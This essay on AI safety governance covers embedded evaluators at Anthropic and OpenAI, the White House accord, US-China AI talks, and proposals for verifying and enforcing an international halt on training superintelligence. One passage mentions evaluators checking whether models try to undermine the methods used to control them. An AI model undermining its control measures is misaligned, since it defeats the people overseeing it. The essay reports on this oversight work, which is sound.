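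Anthropic kept most of its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that METR staff had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

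Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, has a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, because an evaluator who could lose a large contract has a reason to be lenient.

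OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests.

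Altman had promised "employee-like access", but many safety researchers said the program didn't provide it. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must bring in OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI says there are no standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

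OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report. We can't tell from outside who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

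In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily letting credible groups do valuable investigations, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later, weaker promise made at the White House. That makes it harder to say how much of the programme is due to Anthropic's example.

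Gyges doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement is a real check, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives. He was writing in September, and the right to publish without approval answers part of this objection. But METR still can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. An evaluator's report might lead a government to order a stop, if the government is willing.

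### The White House accord

So far, the US government has not wanted to slow AI development. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

On 29 September, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a company could adopt all these measures without slowing its AI development.

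The accord weakens the claim that joint restraint can't begin, because six competitors accepted some of the same duties on the same day. But they agreed to the easy part, since hiring an auditor means a small expense and some embarrassment for a company, while slowing down might make it lose its lead. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't sign, so the accord also leaves out some of the rivals that American companies most often cite as a reason not to slow down.

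### Washington and Beijing

Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

At the September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to start a regular dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

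On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue on AI to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue.

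That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

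It isn't clear whether this was the exchange due by November. The leaders discussed AI, but reports of the summit don't mention a separate session where officials compared testing methods. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says the meeting produced no major breakthrough, although China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

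The United States and China remained rivals throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Amodei would probably see such controls as a way to make a careful lead possible, but they may also make China less willing to trust an American proposal to slow down. On the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

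Trump's refusal is a strong reason to think a joint slowdown is unlikely while he is president. It doesn't show that the two governments couldn't carry one out together, since he refused to try. A channel for reporting incidents and a shared way of testing models would also be useful to a later government that did want to try.

The United States may not be the only obstacle to a slowdown. Xi has called for coordination and human control, which don't require China to slow its AI development. Neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does the same, so we don't know how either would respond to such an offer.

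## What a collective halt would have to stop, check and enforce

If Washington or Beijing offered to slow down, the two governments would have to agree on what to stop, how to check that it had stopped, and what to do about anyone who carried on. Several groups have already drafted answers.

### Four proposals

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also cover the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research into better algorithms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, hosted on their book's website, defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government could wait for an AI to reach that level, so the draft also sets limits that apply much earlier.

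Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the number of operations, or individual calculations, that developers may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
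- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

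*A Narrow Path* is a plan in three phases. New laws and institutions would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep the controls from collapsing, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on deterrence instead of a ban. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

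| Proposal | What it stops | What triggers action | Enforcement | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Superintelligence and the work leading to it | Unauthorised development above set limits | Governments, under a treaty | No set date |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research into better methods | Credible evidence of a violation | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes | When researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems, among other conditions |
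| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | Nothing further, since the rules should apply immediately | National laws, then international oversight | After at least 20 years, once controllable AI has a scientific basis |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One state's bid for dominance | The bid itself | Sabotage by rivals | No set date |

Deterrence needs no treaty, but a government would still have to know what its rivals were building. It is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing, so a state might attack a harmless one or overlook a dangerous one. Verification, the ways parties check on each other, would make both mistakes less likely.

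### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that the AI work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country isn't doing other large-scale work in secret.

Both jobs start with the chips. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to report every group of more than 16 H100s, and governments would compare these reports with sales records from chip and server companies. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

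If the records don't match, inspectors would next look for the data centres themselves. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has become a secret data centre.

The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how fast the chips would run.

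| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | More difficult still |

Finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a year would take more than 3,000 chips, a project large enough that a determined intelligence agency would have a good chance of finding it. However, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could pass the legal limit in under three hours.

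Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Most AI chips are in a small number of large sites, so most of the world's AI computing power would be under observation within days. Their treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find them all, which looks unrealistic when their own timetable allows two years.

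### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data with each other to train a model than to run one. Slow cables between chips would therefore let people use existing models but not train new ones.

Inspectors could also have the operator of a data centre declare every job its chips had done, then rerun a random sample of those jobs on computers they trusted. If 1% of the declared jobs were secret training in disguise, rerunning 300 jobs would give inspectors about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false declaration. Power meters would help to show whether the operator had left out any jobs.

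This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration, but the same job can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat could design data and code to fool the test. Baker and colleagues list both among the problems that need research.

They describe six sources of evidence, each of which might eventually be enough by itself:

- security features inside the chips that keep a record of their activity
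- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Governments could use the last three now, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. The first three need much more development before they could stop a determined state from cheating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with sufficiently secure monitoring features are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

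Baker and colleagues were also writing about thousands of chips running for months. Applying their methods to every group of 17 chips, as the MIRI draft might require, would be much harder.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. Newer models do much more of this research. An agreement made now would probably have to cover how people use existing models too, and it is unclear how well anyone could check such use.

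*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the task of confirming that safety test results are authentic. This would matter most for a pause that ended once developers had shown their systems to be safe. Ideally, an agreement would require each system to be judged on the evidence for its safety, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to do this, so limits on training are a substitute.

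### Inspectors and informants

If one country suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

But the draft requires a consensus of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto the other's request to inspect its sites. This is a serious weakness, although a veto would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

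Whistleblowers could report what inspectors miss. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 22% if 50 people know and over 99% if 1,000 know. The MIRI draft would encourage whistleblowing by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

People's decisions aren't independent in a police state, though. The huge Soviet germ weapons programme ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and told Britain about it. Small projects would be even harder to detect, especially if they were looking for better algorithms and needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

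### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Draft AI treaties often borrow from nuclear arms control, as in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This monitoring is good evidence that countries will sometimes let foreigners watch their commercial sites permanently.

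However, nuclear material is easier to control than AI in several ways. Uranium ore is no use in a bomb until someone enriches it, whereas ordinary businesses own AI chips. A country that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, but copying a trained model leaves the original intact. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, inspectors can't get it back.

Some features of chips help inspectors. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and chip owners typically replace them after a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

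A halt would also have to meet a higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has met. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Four extra nuclear powers in more than 50 years is arguably a good record for a nuclear treaty, but an AI treaty would have to prevent every such failure if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

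### How a compute limit wears out

The falling cost of training would gradually defeat a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one will take

10²⁶ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

operations in five years. That is below the 10²⁴ limit, so developers could train it legally if the inspectors approved the methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, perhaps because AI was doing much of the research, the figure would be 10²⁶ / 6⁵, or about 10²².

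| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Falls below 10²⁴ after | Falls below 10²² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 4 × 10²⁵ | 25 years | 51 years |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²³ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

The number of chips that people could safely own without monitoring would shrink at the same rate. If that limit is 16 H100s today, then with threefold yearly gains even one H100 would be too many after about two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt would be possible and think would be wrong.

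Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold gain per year.

These rates come from a period when researchers could test their ideas on ever larger training runs. Halting those runs would probably slow progress even without a ban on research, but is unlikely to slow it to 1.2-fold a year while thousands of people still do this research.

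### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research that was prohibited outright. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and these restrictions would considerably reduce people's liberty. A student who discovered a better training method on her laptop could break the law by telling her classmates. Governments would also question people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where those people now worked and place auditors in some organisations.

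Relatively few people would face this kind of surveillance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. But the restrictions would also apply to the millions of people who know the basics of AI.

The United States has restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. This precedent is less encouraging because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

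Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, much as an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in the 1990s. Paying each of the 5,000 researchers $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026. This would be much better than threatening them with prison, but it wouldn't stop people who cared more about the work than the money.

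A short pause could avoid most of these drawbacks. If training efficiency triples each year, it grows only about 1.7-fold in six months, so a brief limit on large training runs would still be effective without restrictions on research.

### Who would have to join

A collective halt would have to include both the United States and China. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

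The countries that make chips come next. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in them, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's disputed status is a complication, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and could do something similar for AI.

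Together, these countries could cut off the supply of advanced AI chips to almost anyone except China. China already makes some AI chips and has strong reasons to make more. ASML needed about two decades to turn its most advanced method into a machine for mass production, but China can now copy a method that has already been shown to work. A reasonable guess is that the present concentration will last another five to ten years. An agreement like the MIRI draft, which would require American and Chinese consent for sales of chip-making equipment, could extend it.

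The main countries would gain and lose different things:

- **The United States** would give up its lead, and its companies would lose much of the return on their investments. In exchange, it would no longer have to fear that China might build a superintelligence first.
- **China** would give up its chance to overtake the United States. But the draft presumes that members may buy AI chips from each other, so China might get chips that American export controls now deny it. Many American politicians would find this hard to accept.
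- **Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea** would lose sales if members limited how many chips companies could make. They could ask for compensation, because the agreement would depend on them.
- **Most other countries** would keep access to existing AI and would no longer bear a risk that they had never accepted. They would also wait longer for any cures, and the rules would come from a council on which they had no vote.

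### Persuading and compelling holdouts

Access to chips is the best incentive for countries to join. Under the MIRI draft, members could buy AI chips if they accepted monitoring, while outsiders normally couldn't buy them. Members would also restrict sales of other advanced chips to outsiders, which would affect far more than a country's AI industry. Some companies would still lobby their governments to stay out, hoping to profit from products their rivals were no longer allowed to develop.

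If exclusion didn't work, members could use sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to take such measures themselves.

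Such attacks have happened before. The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Sanctions alone did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

Treaty members could credibly threaten force only against weaker countries. An attack on a data centre in China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war, and a treaty clause declaring the attack legitimate wouldn't make much difference to a government whose territory had been bombed. Members could probably compel a small country to stop, but the United States and China would have to be willing to.

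Members would also have to keep wanting the halt. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters. Nobody could force a superpower to do this. A country that kept a million H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in little more than a day.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use. A possible compromise is a switch in each data centre that lets the other superpower shut the centre down, though each government would have to trust that nobody would use the switch without good reason.

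### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several depend heavily on how governments design the pause.

**Secret and military development.** A ban might push AI work into secrecy or into less cooperative countries. If it exempted national security, the armed forces might continue the work with less public oversight, and a small group might find it easier to seize power. The MIRI draft has no general military exemption, and Bostrom accepts that a well-verified international ban might avoid this danger. But the draft allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, where a government would be most likely to cheat.

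**Accumulated hardware and algorithms.** Suppose a pause stops only large training runs, while each year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and training becomes three times as efficient. After five years, developers could train with the equivalent of nearly 7,800 times (2⁵ × 3⁵) as much computing power as before, and might make a sudden leap that nobody had prepared for. After six months, the increase would be only about 2.4-fold.

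Advocates of a halt can reply that their proposals cover more than training. The MIRI draft would restrict research and let the council limit chip production. This is a good reply, but it means a long pause has to be strict to be safe, which makes the next problem worse.

Bostrom worries that a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence that only one to ten people controlled. They would limit the new enforcement powers and make them transparent. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but much weaker if it is decades away, because people would then be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

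A brief moratorium could also become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always intends to get into the cold water, but never right now. Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement has conditions for ending and a review every three years. But both the United States and China would have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength, because governments could not easily weaken the agreement under short-term pressure.

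If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom therefore prefers to wait until developers have a system they can study. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that once it exists, governments would have to control every use of it as well as its training. They seem right that waiting is risky. But governments may be unwilling to act without clearer evidence of danger, and abandoning a pause after a few months might make a later one harder to arrange.

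Other items on the list would be harder to fix by changing the design. A pause might cause a recession, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. But, as Bostrom acknowledges, even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety work.

### How feasible each kind of stop is

The ratings below are rough judgements of the chance of success if the American and Chinese governments both seriously tried.

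**A short pause** of up to six months is highly feasible, with perhaps an 80% chance of success. The two governments could suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. They would not need new kinds of chips, restrictions on research or the consent of every other country. Either side could cheat with a hidden data centre, but would have little time to benefit from it. Bostrom, who is wary of longer bans, thinks such limited cooperation might be possible.

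Governments could also arrange a short pause quickly. According to *The Scramble*, they will first try to manage superintelligence during something like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when about 15 American officials made the key decisions in 13 days. Governments probably couldn't negotiate a 15-article treaty that fast, but they could agree to switch off some data centres. They would be more likely to succeed if they had tested the inspections beforehand, and their new channel for AI incidents might help.

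**A conditional pause**, which would end once developers met agreed safety standards, has roughly an even chance of working if it lasts no more than about five years. Chip production would probably still be concentrated enough for inspectors to track new chips, and better monitoring devices might be ready before the pause ended. The governments would need some restrictions on research, because even threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would make the 10²⁴ limit ineffective in just over four years.

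The conditions for ending a pause would be a problem. Bostrom notes that sensible safety standards are hard to define precisely, and each government would suspect the other of interpreting them to suit itself. Conditions such as "a consensus that alignment methods work" could keep the pause going for decades, making it as hard to maintain as an indefinite halt.

**An indefinite halt** is much less feasible at present, with perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of lasting 30 years. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the agreement collapses or someone secretly gets around it. It has a 77% chance of surviving five years but only a 21% chance of surviving 30. For an even chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 2.3%, through several changes of leadership in both countries and while chips and algorithms became harder to control.

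A halt would be more likely to succeed if governments destroyed most of the existing chips, or if an accident convinced nearly everyone that superintelligence was too dangerous to build. Even a halt that eventually failed might give researchers 10 or 20 more years to work on safety.
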